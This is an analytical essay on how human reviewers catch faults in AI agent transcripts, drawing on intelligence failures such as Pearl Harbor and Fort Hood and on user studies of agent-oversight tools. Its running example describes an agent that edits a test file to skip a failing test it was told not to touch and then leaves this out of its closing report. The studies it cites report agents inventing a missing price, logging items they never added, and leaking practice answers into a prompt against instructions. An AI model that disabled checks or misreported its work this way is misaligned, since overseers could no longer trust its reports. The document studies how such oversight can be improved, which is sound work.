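| Evidence | The agent hid a failure | The agent thought the test was wrong | The agent forgot the instruction and summarised carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test still failed after the attempted fix | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent edited the test file without opening it first | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
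| The closing message doesn't mention the skipped test | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

The reviewer next refines the table. The top row fits every hypothesis, so it can't help to choose between them, and the reviewer can delete it. Deleting it is useful because a test that wouldn't pass looks like a motive, and the reviewer might otherwise give it a lot of weight.

The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it to the one with the most evidence for it. The evidence counts against the idea that the agent thought the test was wrong, because an agent with that opinion would probably have read the test and told the user about it.

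Next, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on just one or two items, and here it does. If the full output of action 4 showed the test's code, the agent could have judged the test without opening the file, and the middle row would no longer support the conclusion. The reviewer should look at that output before going further.

Finally, the analyst reports how likely every hypothesis is, not just the favourite, and what later observations would change the assessment. The table can't distinguish concealment from carelessness, but other runs might. The agent's silence here looks more like concealment if it usually mentions skipped tests when nobody has forbidden skipping them, and more like carelessness if it never mentions them.

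This analysis is worthwhile only if it matters why the agent acted as it did. The agent broke an instruction and made a false report under every hypothesis in the table, so someone only counting such cases can record both problems and move on. A safety team deciding whether an agent is deceptive needs the table more.

Controlled trials give limited support to the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested the method on a task with far more evidence than the usual laboratory puzzle. It reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it didn't follow all the steps.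 The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers thought it might make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

Most transcript reviewers have never worked in intelligence, so the more encouraging result may apply better to them. One favourable subgroup is still too little evidence to justify making every reviewer fill in tables. The easiest part of the method to adopt is probably the question asked at each row, "Would I also expect to see this if the agent were innocent?", because a reviewer can ask it without drawing a table.

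The method also can't prevent many of the errors in this section, because they happen before it is used. Analysts can't use it to weigh an article that nobody opened or a hypothesis that nobody suggested. It would not have helped the lawyers, but it might have helped the analyst who read two contradictory accounts without noticing, since a table would have placed them side by side.

### Searching a record that is ordered in time

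Some of these results should apply fairly directly to large collections of transcripts. The Cybench researchers' keyword scanner missed refusals for the same reason that the lawyers' queries missed accidents, and reviewers who choose from a list of run titles and closing messages face the same difficulty as analysts choosing from headlines. The lawyers and analysts also stopped searching when they were satisfied, with little idea of what they had missed. Transcript reviewers could check what they have missed by sampling the transcripts they haven't read.

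Agent transcripts are easier to search than legal documents in one respect, because a tool call has to name a file or a command, while a legal memo can refer to an accident in any words its writer likes. A reviewer can list every run in which the agent changed a file in the tests folder, whatever the agent said about it. The list would miss runs in which the agent weakened a test by changing a settings file elsewhere.

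In the Ariane database, later articles were generally more reliable, and the analyst who preferred the later account was right to do so. In a transcript, a later tool result can also correct an earlier one. The last test run, for example, shows the current state of the tests. But the agent's closing message comes after the tool results, and in the invented run it is the least reliable part of the record. A reviewer who gives the most weight to whatever comes last will believe the agent over the test results.

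Important facts also tend to appear in several news articles, so an analyst who missed eight of the nine best articles could still have learned the cause from the ninth. In a single agent run, the only evidence of a problem may be one action, and a reviewer who misses it may miss the problem. Repetition helps again when a reviewer is studying a whole collection of runs. If an agent disables tests in 50 runs, a reviewer who finds ten of them learns that the agent does this, but not how often.

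The biggest difference is probably that legal reviewers can judge most documents one at a time, whereas the test edit in the invented run is a violation only because of the user's earlier instruction. Software that ranks each action separately is unlikely to put that edit near the top. To find this kind of problem, reviewers have to look for something the user ruled out, followed by an action that did it. One way is to list the user's instructions before reading anything else, then check each later action that touches the files, accounts or data those instructions mention. This takes longer than searching for suspicious words, but it can find a violation in an action that looks routine.

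## Official inquiries into warnings that were missed

When intelligence staff miss a real warning and people die, investigators sometimes reconstruct who read what, when they read it and what they did next. These inquiries examine real work, whereas the analysts who researched the Ariane explosion knew they were taking part in a study. Two well-documented cases are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and a 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas. The Fort Hood case is more like transcript review because two people were reading thousands of intercepted messages in the order they arrived.

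### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December still came as a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) attributes this to how the government handled its information, whereas some people have blamed criminal negligence by officers or even a plot by the president. She distinguishes signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant and contradictory material around it. Different agencies held different signals, and secrecy and slow procedures kept people from putting them together.

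History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises some of Wohlstetter's examples. The US had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a potential target, but other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had proved to be false alarms, which made people less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

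Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, some reports pointed to the Panama Canal as the target. If Japan had attacked the canal instead, historians would now cite those reports as the warnings and treat the ones about Pearl Harbor as noise. Reviewers have a similar difficulty telling which events matter in a transcript full of failed commands and abandoned plans, most of which turn out to be harmless.

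*Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an article on the CIA's website, warns about stereotypes of the Japanese. An analyst can reject the parts of a stereotype he knows are false and then accept the opinion of an expert who still believes them. A reviewer who asks a colleague or a language model for a second opinion runs the same risk if both start from the same assumptions about agents.

Sometimes the signal is something that doesn't happen. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence before the attack, and Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, use a probabilistic model to show that this silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time. Their reasoning is Bayesian, meaning that each new observation changes the odds:

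odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if an attack is coming / chance of silence if not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 2% chance and that silence is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is. Observing silence then raises the chance to about 6%. An attack is still unlikely, but a commander might well prepare for a 6% chance of losing a fleet. In a transcript, the equivalent of silence might be an agent skipping a check it usually runs after an edit. Reviewers can only notice this if they know what the agent usually does.

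### Two readers and thousands of messages

On 5 November 2009, Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood and wounded more than 40. Between December 2008 and June 2009, he had exchanged 18 messages with Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen whom the FBI was investigating. FBI staff had read all 18 messages. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former director, to examine how the staff had handled them, and the Webster Commission published its report in 2012.

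An agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed the messages from the Aulaqi investigation. The agent spent about three hours a day reading them, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time on the case. In the six months when Hasan was writing to Aulaqi, they reviewed 7,143 documents according to one chapter of the report and nearly 8,000 according to another. The Commission puts the average at 65 to 70 per working day, rising to 132 in some periods. For each document, they had to decide, among other things, whether it was relevant, whether it needed translation and whether legal privilege might apply. Ideally both men read every document, but they didn't always manage to, and nobody checked their decisions.

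The Commission cites a 2008 exercise in which volunteers, mostly law students, judged the relevance of about 21.5 documents an hour. At that pace, a reviewer could get through about 65 documents in three hours, so the average load doesn't look impossible, but 132 documents would take more than six hours. The volunteers agreed with earlier reviewers of the same documents only 71% of the time. The 18 messages made up roughly one in 400 of the San Diego documents, so the low-prevalence effect may also have made them easier to miss.

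The database, DWS-EDMS, matched only literal text, so a search for "gun" would not find "pistol". Searches could use wildcards and combine terms, as in "Nidal AND Hasan". When the Commission searched the full text for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the 18 messages, because those sent through Aulaqi's website had extra characters next to the address. A search by participant found all 18. The system was also slow, which one agent said discouraged people from searching it.

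When Hasan first wrote, the database had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones. Reviewers had to rely on memory, their own notes or a new search. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of people to watch, but neither he nor the agent recorded Hasan's name or address. An upgrade in February 2009 let users save favourites and copy messages to folders, but it didn't link messages automatically.

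The table shows how the two men classified four of Hasan's messages.

| Date | What Hasan wrote | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2008 | Asked whether Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow soldiers would count as martyrs if they died | Of interest |
| 1 January 2009 | Praised Iran's government for speaking openly and asked about unity among Muslims | Not of interest |
| 22 February 2009 | Gave his phone number and said he had joined the US military at 17 and trained as a psychiatrist | Not of interest |
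| 31 May 2009 | Repeated a speaker's case for suicide bombing and said the logic seemed to make sense | Analyst: needs review. Agent: not of interest |

The agent found the January message again a few days later while searching for a reply to the first one. He was now reading it together with the question about killing soldiers, and this time he included it in a warning to another office.

San Diego had identified an Army officer called Nidal Hasan but wasn't sure that he was the person writing to Aulaqi. The February message would have removed most of that doubt, but the analyst didn't connect it with the earlier warning.

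The agent dismissed the May message because Hasan seemed to be describing someone else's opinion. The agent was also reading mainly to learn about Aulaqi, and called finding other suspicious people a "fringe benefit". A transcript reviewer looking only for reward hacking could easily pass over a deleted database in the same way.

### What happened when another office took over

After the first message, the FBI's San Diego office considered circulating a report to other agencies. A colleague had looked Hasan up in a military database and misread "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, as "communications officer". The agent feared that someone in that job might see the report and learn of the investigation, so he didn't send it. On 7 January 2009, he instead sent the first two messages to the FBI's Washington office, because Hasan worked in its area. He marked the request as routine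 and let that office decide what action, if any, to take.

Almost 50 days later, a supervisor in Washington assigned the request to a Defense Department agent working with the FBI, who first read it 90 days after that and completed it in four hours. He looked at about 65 pages of personnel records, which contained praise for Hasan's research on Islam and military service, and concluded that the messages were part of that research. He and his supervisor decided against an interview because they thought it might expose the Aulaqi investigation and damage Hasan's career.

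The investigator didn't search the DWS-EDMS database because he didn't know it existed. By then it held 14 more messages between Hasan and Aulaqi, including two from Aulaqi, but Washington's reply described Hasan's messages as unanswered.

The San Diego agent thought this assessment was "slim" and had a colleague ask for more. Washington offered to look again if San Diego had further information. It did, but each office treated Hasan as the other's responsibility. The agent and the analyst assumed Washington had already searched the database, so they didn't search it themselves.

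The economist Thomas Schelling had described this kind of failure in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes. He wrote that surprise includes dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", and that people tend to wait until they are certain the danger is real, by which time it is usually too late.

The Commission found that individual reviewers had made mistakes, but it considered their working conditions unreasonable rather than their actions. Reading messages one by one in order of arrival encouraged them to classify each message and move on rather than return to earlier ones. The Commission recommended that one team do the daily reading, that another analyse the collection as a whole, and that someone regularly test samples of the reviewers' decisions. These recommendations come from a single case, and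 the Commission didn't test whether they work.

### Where a warning can get lost

A warning can fail at four points, and the right-hand column of the table gives a counterpart in transcript review for each. These counterparts are analogies, since neither case involved AI agents.

| Point of failure | Fort Hood | Analogy in transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | The FBI had no access to local Army files that recorded Hasan's poor performance and probation | The software doesn't save the agent's reasoning or the final state of its files |
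| Not opened | Washington didn't look at the 14 later messages | Nobody selects the transcript, or the reviewer reads only a flagged extract |
| Read but not recognised | San Diego classified the message about suicide bombing as not of interest | The reviewer sees the agent edit a test and takes it for routine work |
| Recognised but not acted on | San Diego considered Washington's assessment inadequate but dropped the matter | A reviewer reports a faulty task, but the benchmark's owners keep publishing scores from it |

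The same message can belong in different rows for different people. Reviewers in San Diego had read the 14 later messages without seeing their importance, while those in Washington never opened them. A better search tool would have helped the Washington reviewers find the messages, but the San Diego reviewers needed a way to see them together.

To test whether collecting more information would have helped, the Commission searched the FBI's main databases for anything else about Hasan and found nothing that the FBI could have acted on before the shooting. It also read the surviving emails from the two weeks before the attack and found no sign of imminent violence. More intercepted messages probably wouldn't have changed how investigators in Washington viewed Hasan, though the Army's local files might have.

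In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes a similar breakdown for intelligence warnings in general. She separately grades how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning was passed through the organisation, and how receptive decision-makers were. Each is a matter of degree, and a warning can do well on one and badly on another. For example, San Diego's first warning was fairly good as analysis, but the hand-over to Washington went badly.

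### The trouble with studying only failures

Inquiries begin after a disaster, so investigators concentrate on warnings that came true. Ikani notes that academic research also tends to focus on isolated failures. This makes it hard to judge whether a proposed rule would work in ordinary use.

Suppose the FBI had decided to investigate everyone who wrote to Aulaqi about violence against soldiers. The San Diego reviewers had read 29,041 documents by the day of the shooting. If one in 200 of those documents was such a message (an invented figure), the rule would have picked out about 145 messages. The inquiry shows that Hasan's would have been among them, but not how many of the others came from harmless people. Its findings therefore aren't enough to calculate the rule's precision or how many dangerous people the rule would have missed.

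Successful warnings can also look like mistakes. In a footnote in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts cites Avi Shlaim's point that an enemy may call off an attack because it has lost surprise. The analysts who predicted the attack then appear to have been wrong.

Another of Betts's footnotes has a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year he denied other people's predictions of war, and he said he "was only wrong twice". If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but he failed to predict either world war.

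### Hindsight

Warnings look clearer once people know what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports experiments in which learning an outcome made people judge it to have been more likely and changed which facts they considered relevant. This happened with both likely and unlikely outcomes, even when the researchers had told people a false one. Telling people to ignore the outcome didn't remove the effect.

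A week before the shooting, Hasan emailed his brother instructions for his money in case he died or was captured. The Army was about to send him to Afghanistan, and the Commission thought the email would raise suspicion only in hindsight.

People who know the outcome can still disagree about the evidence. After the Fort Hood shooting, officials called the messages with Aulaqi "fairly benign", while Mother Jones found them chilling, according to the magazine's *Internal Documents Reveal How the FBI Blew Fort Hood*. Officials had a reason to play the messages down, and a magazine running a story about FBI failures had a reason to play them up.

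The Commission tried to limit hindsight by asking what each person could have known on a given date. For example, it checked what a search would have returned if the reviewers had used only the names and addresses they knew then. This method works well for questions about search results, but less well for judgements about meaning. The Washington supervisor said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages, but he said this after the shooting.

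Transcript teams can do better than official inquiries because they can repeat the reading. If someone discovers a missed problem, the team can put that transcript into an ordinary batch and give it to reviewers who haven't heard about the problem. If most of them also miss it, the first reviewer probably wasn't unusually careless, and the team should look at its method instead.

### Whether such failures are inevitable

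Betts argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about what it means, and reforms decay over time. He also thinks analysts get too much of the blame. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes his view that the most crucial mistakes usually come from the decision-makers who use intelligence, and seldom from those who collect it.

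Betts argues that the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems. Assuming the worst, for instance, produces false alarms, which can make later warnings less convincing. Israel's military leaders thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Because the chief of staff had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers in October.

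A lesson drawn from one failure can also be wrong for the next. Betts notes that Israel's leaders ignored warning signs in 1973 because they trusted finished analyses that played down the risk of war. During the Cyprus crisis a year later, a habit of focusing on the latest raw reports instead of finished analyses contributed to an American failure. Similarly, if a transcript team misses a problem and then tells its reviewers to distrust summaries, they may have too many details to interpret the next one.

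In his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts still expected big failures from even the best systems. According to FAS, he recommended gradual changes over ambitious ones, which might do more damage than they repaired. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always available beforehand. Much research in the field looks for ways to use those signals better.

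That research can be worthwhile even if Betts is right, because failures can become rarer without disappearing. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that their model might have given commanders useful information before Pearl Harbor, even though the probability of each possible attack was low. They don't claim it would have predicted the attack with confidence. This seems a reasonable reply, although anyone who builds a model after the event already knows which signals to include.

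Betts's pessimism probably applies less to transcript review. Surprise attacks are rare, so a government can seldom tell whether a reform has helped, but a review team has thousands of saved transcripts and can compare two ways of reading them. His point about decision-makers applies more readily, because even a perfect reviewer can't make a company delay a product or withdraw a score.

Case reports can show how several small failures combine, which is hard to reproduce in a short experiment, but not how often each kind of failure happens. They also let people check a proposed remedy against a real sequence of events. After the shooting, the FBI abolished requests that let the receiving office decide whether to act. The Commission and the staff involved agreed that this wouldn't have changed the result, because San Diego would still have left the decision to Washington.

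A required list of databases to search looks more promising, because the Commission concluded that it would have led Washington to the later messages. It is less certain that the investigator would have understood them, since two people who knew the Aulaqi case far better had already read them and not pursued them.

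## User studies of people checking what an agent did

The Fort Hood reviewers read the right messages and still misjudged them, but an inquiry could not test whether other people would have done better. Researchers can test this in user studies by giving several people the same record of an agent's work, with faults the researchers already know about, and counting the faults each person finds. The record is a game replay in the older studies and the kind of transcript that reviewers read in those from 2026.

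### Fights that hide quieter events

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, showed ten pairs of students a 16-minute replay and told them that an AI with some flaws controlled one of the players. Both players were in fact human professionals, because the researchers couldn't find an AI that played well enough. The students knew the game, but none studied computer science. They could pause, rewind and move around the map, and they wrote down every decision they thought was critical to the result.

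The pairs noted 228 decisions, 85% of which were about building or fighting. Eight pairs counted new bases as critical, since the extra resources support a larger army. The players built eight new bases, but only one of these pairs noted them all, and on average the eight pairs noted about four in five. In nine cases the researchers could tell that something had distracted a pair from a new base, and in eight of those it was a fight or an army that might be about to start one. The pairs stopped noting scouting, which means sending a unit to look at the opponent, at about the time the fighting began, although the players continued to scout.

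Penney and colleagues explain this with foraging theory. On a website or in program code, a reader usually has few links to follow, but each can lead to a long chain of others. In the replay, dozens of things were only a click or two away, and most of them changed while the viewer was looking elsewhere. Fights gave such strong cues, which the theory calls "scent", that they drew people away from events they valued more. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs missed a base built 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at.

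Spending more time did not reliably help pairs find more bases. The pair that found all eight spent 55 minutes and rewound 12 times, but the slowest pair found six in 61 minutes, and two of the fastest pairs found seven in about 21 minutes each.

In a transcript, a long series of error messages might draw attention the way a fight does, while the edit that switches off a test in the invented run is as easy to overlook as a new base. But a saved transcript doesn't move on while the reader is looking at something else, so distraction may be less of a problem for transcript reviewers. The students were also picking out important decisions, not errors, so they "missed" a base only by their own standard of what mattered.

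Students asked each other 202 questions aloud. Of these, 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, a viewer that explains why an agent acted won't help much if its users can't see what the agent did.

### Giving reviewers a procedure

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how members of the same research group at Oregon State University spent several years trying to help people judge an AI by explaining its reasoning to them. In one experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple tank game and saw no explanations, one of two kinds, or both. Only those who saw both kinds described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who saw none. Nobody's predictions of the AI's next move seemed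 to improve over 14 decisions. After a second study with 22 people, the researchers realised that participants had to invent a way of working while trying to understand the AI.

So the researchers gave assessors a version of the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to discuss what had happened in training exercises, and which hospitals and fire services later adapted. The version for AI has seven steps. A facilitator leads the first three and the person assessing the AI does the rest, repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision. The right-hand column below applies the steps to action 5 of the invented run.

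| Step | Applied to the invented run |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the domain | A billing program and its tests |
| 2. Explain the agent's objective | Fix the date bug without changing the tests |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | After the second failed test, the agent should try another fix or report the failure |
| 4. Identify what happened | It edited the test file to skip the test |
| 5. Describe why | Its fix had not worked, and skipping the test removed the failure |
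| 6. State what this decision teaches | The agent may switch off a test it can't pass |
| 7. State what all the decisions teach | Its closing message is a poor guide to the test results |

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge et al., 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. They watched an AI lose a game based on StarCraft and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points. Everyone saw the same diagrams of the moves the AI had considered and the results it predicted. The diagrams contained ten bugs. In one, the AI predicted two new soldiers from a single building that can produce only one per round.

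The 33 people in the review group wrote down what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label each problem. The other 32 wrote down only what the AI had done and searched the diagram however they liked.

| | After-action review | No set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 23% | 8% |
| Average precision | 18% | 12% |
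| Average number of problems reported | 13 | 6 |

For each of the ten bugs, more people in the review group found it. Khanna and colleagues say this group was almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. Recall, the share of bugs found, rose about threefold.

People's precision rose, which suggests that the procedure improved the search itself. If they had only become more willing to report problems, their precision would probably have fallen. Even so, people using the procedure missed about three-quarters of the bugs, and the researchers had exaggerated some of the bugs because people in trial sessions hardly ever found the natural versions.

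The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may come from more reading. The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Dodge and colleagues think predicting a decision before seeing it keeps reviewers alert, but both groups in this experiment made predictions, so that can't explain the difference. The rule about finishing each row seems a more likely cause, because it made people look at parts of the diagram they might otherwise have skipped. A transcript team could easily copy that rule by having reviewers give a verdict on each stretch of a run before going on to the next.

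### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows users its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

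In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: order a pizza, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The result was wrong in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, although the browser showed only two.

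In the second study, the researchers replaced the long record with three shorter displays, though participants could still open the full version. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links from its claims to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own three tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

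The third study was a controlled comparison of the old display with a new one. The new display added a specification to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
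|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By their convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants caught errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and they were much more confident when they missed an error (0.85). These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence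 runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

The published averages also show how many errors people caught, because only certain counts could produce them. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The new display may still help people catch errors, since 24 judgements are too few to reveal a moderate improvement.

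The change in confidence could matter more to a review team than the time saved. With the old display, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a colleague who rechecked the verdicts they were least sure of would have found some of the mistakes. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases, so rechecking those verdicts would have been little better than rechecking verdicts at random.

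The green ticks next to the requirements may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly said it was met. In a real version, software would write the list and could add its own errors.

### Looking up an answer and noticing an error

A better viewer did improve accuracy in another experiment. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a new viewer with an existing dashboard for the same agent. Eight people read records of 19- to 40-minute runs in which the agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each record, such as how long the agent had spent on each activity and which files it had produced. Accuracy rose from 80% with the dashboard to 93% with the new viewer, and the average time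 per question fell from 145 seconds to 90. Both differences were statistically significant, though a single score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

The two studies probably disagree because they set different tasks. Zhao and colleagues wrote the questions and told participants where in the viewer to look for the answers. The participants in the Microsoft study had to decide for themselves what might be wrong. Roughly speaking, a reviewer catches an error only after three things go right:

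chance of catching an error = chance of checking the right thing × chance of reading it correctly × chance of recognising that it is wrong

To catch an error, a reviewer must think to check the right thing, find the facts, and recognise the fault. A lookup question tests only the second step, which is the one a better viewer mostly improves. If a reviewer thinks to check the right thing in half of all faulty runs, and always recognises a fault once they have the facts, raising their success at finding the facts from 80% to 93% raises the share of errors caught from 40% to about 47%. Among 24 wrong answers, that is fewer than two extra catches. Both results could therefore be correct, and a viewer that makes lookup much better might still make little visible difference to error-finding.

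In one of the records in the AgentGUI study, the agent scored 100% on its practice questions and 42% on the real test, because it had written the practice answers into its final prompt, which its instructions forbade. Someone could correctly report how long each stage took and which files it produced without wondering why the two scores were so far apart. The experiment didn't measure whether participants would have noticed this without a question that led them to it.

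Fast lookup is still useful. A reviewer who already knows what to look for, such as whether the agent edited a test, can check more runs per hour and ask more questions about each one. But a team choosing between two viewers should test how well reviewers find hidden errors with each, because a quiz about the contents of a transcript could easily favour the wrong viewer.

### Comparing one source with another

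In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement in error-finding. Their program turns a finished run into a graph, with a box for each operation and arrows for the data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some runs through a chat window that showed the agent's progress and final output, and others with the graph as well. They reached the correct verdict in 15 of 23 reviews with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it. They also recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78% without it.

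The benefit depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault in the run | Caught with chat only | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Nothing put the non-fiction books on a sheet of their own | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of existing reviews but didn't use it to leave out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

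A wrong destination or a missing branch changes the shape of the graph, so people could see it. The fictional place didn't change the shape, and people had to look closely at the CV to notice it. Likewise, a graph of the invented run would show the edit to the test file, but not that the user had forbidden it.

Participants also did much better when they compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the instructions. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 reviews, while those who cross-checked were right in 17 of 23. Even without the graph, those who cross-checked were right in 6 of 10 reviews. Participants chose how to review, so careful people may cross-check more and also notice more. Still, cross-checking takes little effort, and in the case of the pizza order, a glance at the browser would have exposed the false log entry.

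Every run in the experiment contained a fault, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. This is a serious weakness, because Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the graph helped people distinguish good runs from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. Suspicion alone is an unlikely explanation, because the detailed results show that the graph helped most where it displayed the fault most plainly. Including some faultless runs would have settled the question.

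### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in the second Microsoft study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One thought they could have followed a similar process. Another was satisfied that the agent had visited a logical website and opened the right directory. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers with the flowchart, the display that gave the agent's process the most prominence.

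The trouble is that an agent that gets the answer wrong has usually followed a sensible plan too. To calculate the saving on aquarium passes, it looks up the prices, multiplies and subtracts, whether it finds the child's price or makes one up. Say, with invented numbers, that the plan looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a right answer and 85% of runs with a wrong one, and that half of all answers are wrong. After seeing a reasonable plan, the chance that the answer is wrong is

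0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 47%

so the reviewer has learned almost nothing. An unreasonable plan is much more informative, since it raises the chance of a wrong answer to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. This fits the study, in which several participants did find errors by noticing that the agent had left out a necessary step. Reviewers can use the overall process to reject a run, but they need something else to accept one.

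A short summary makes this worse because it tends to keep the plan and leave out the details where things went wrong. Removing the process altogether doesn't work well either. Participants who used the specification struggled to fit the separate items together and went back to the full record more often than with the other displays.

Checks that couldn't have revealed the error also reassured people. In the controlled study, they often verified the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed a mistake somewhere else. For example, the sum for the aquarium passes can be correct even if it includes a made-up price. Others were reassured just by seeing evidence, and one participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of.

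An agent's omissions are even harder to check. One participant said they could verify particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. A viewer could help by listing what the agent looked for and didn't find. Participants liked that the specification did this, and one thought the other displays gave an impression of confidence where the agent had found nothing.

Experienced researchers run into the same difficulty. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and engineers who use agents for their own work. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan, and only later found a programming error that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that an agent had used 20 samples in an experiment meant to use 2,000.

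### Feeling better informed

Suh and colleagues built Atlas to make decisions like these easier to see. It draws a long research run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. It can also arrange the papers and findings as a table, timeline or graph. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. Participants had 20 minutes to review each run.

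Participants rated how clear each tool made the agent's decisions on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6.0 for Atlas and 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. They also found the work less demanding with Atlas, and all fourteen felt more confident about what to do next. The chat log contained the same abandoned directions as the tree, but participants often failed to notice them there. Several used the tree to pick out abandoned ideas they wanted to follow up.

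These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a run. Participants in the Microsoft study also felt more confident in their verdicts with the new display, but they caught no more errors. Atlas may well have improved actual understanding, since noticing an abandoned direction helps someone plan the next experiment. The researchers could test whether it helps people catch mistakes by planting a few bad decisions in the runs and counting how many participants find them.

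The ratings also don't show whether the tree represents the run accurately. Its branches and reasons depend on what the agent recorded about its own choices. If the agent took a shortcut without describing it as a choice, the tree might have no branch for it, and a reviewer who relies on the tree could be less likely to find it than one who reads the log.

### When the standard of correctness moves

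Errors are harder to count when people change their minds about what they want. In the first Microsoft study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was good enough. Others added to their pizza order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format after seeing the result. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charges different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average, another the maximum and the third the weekend price.

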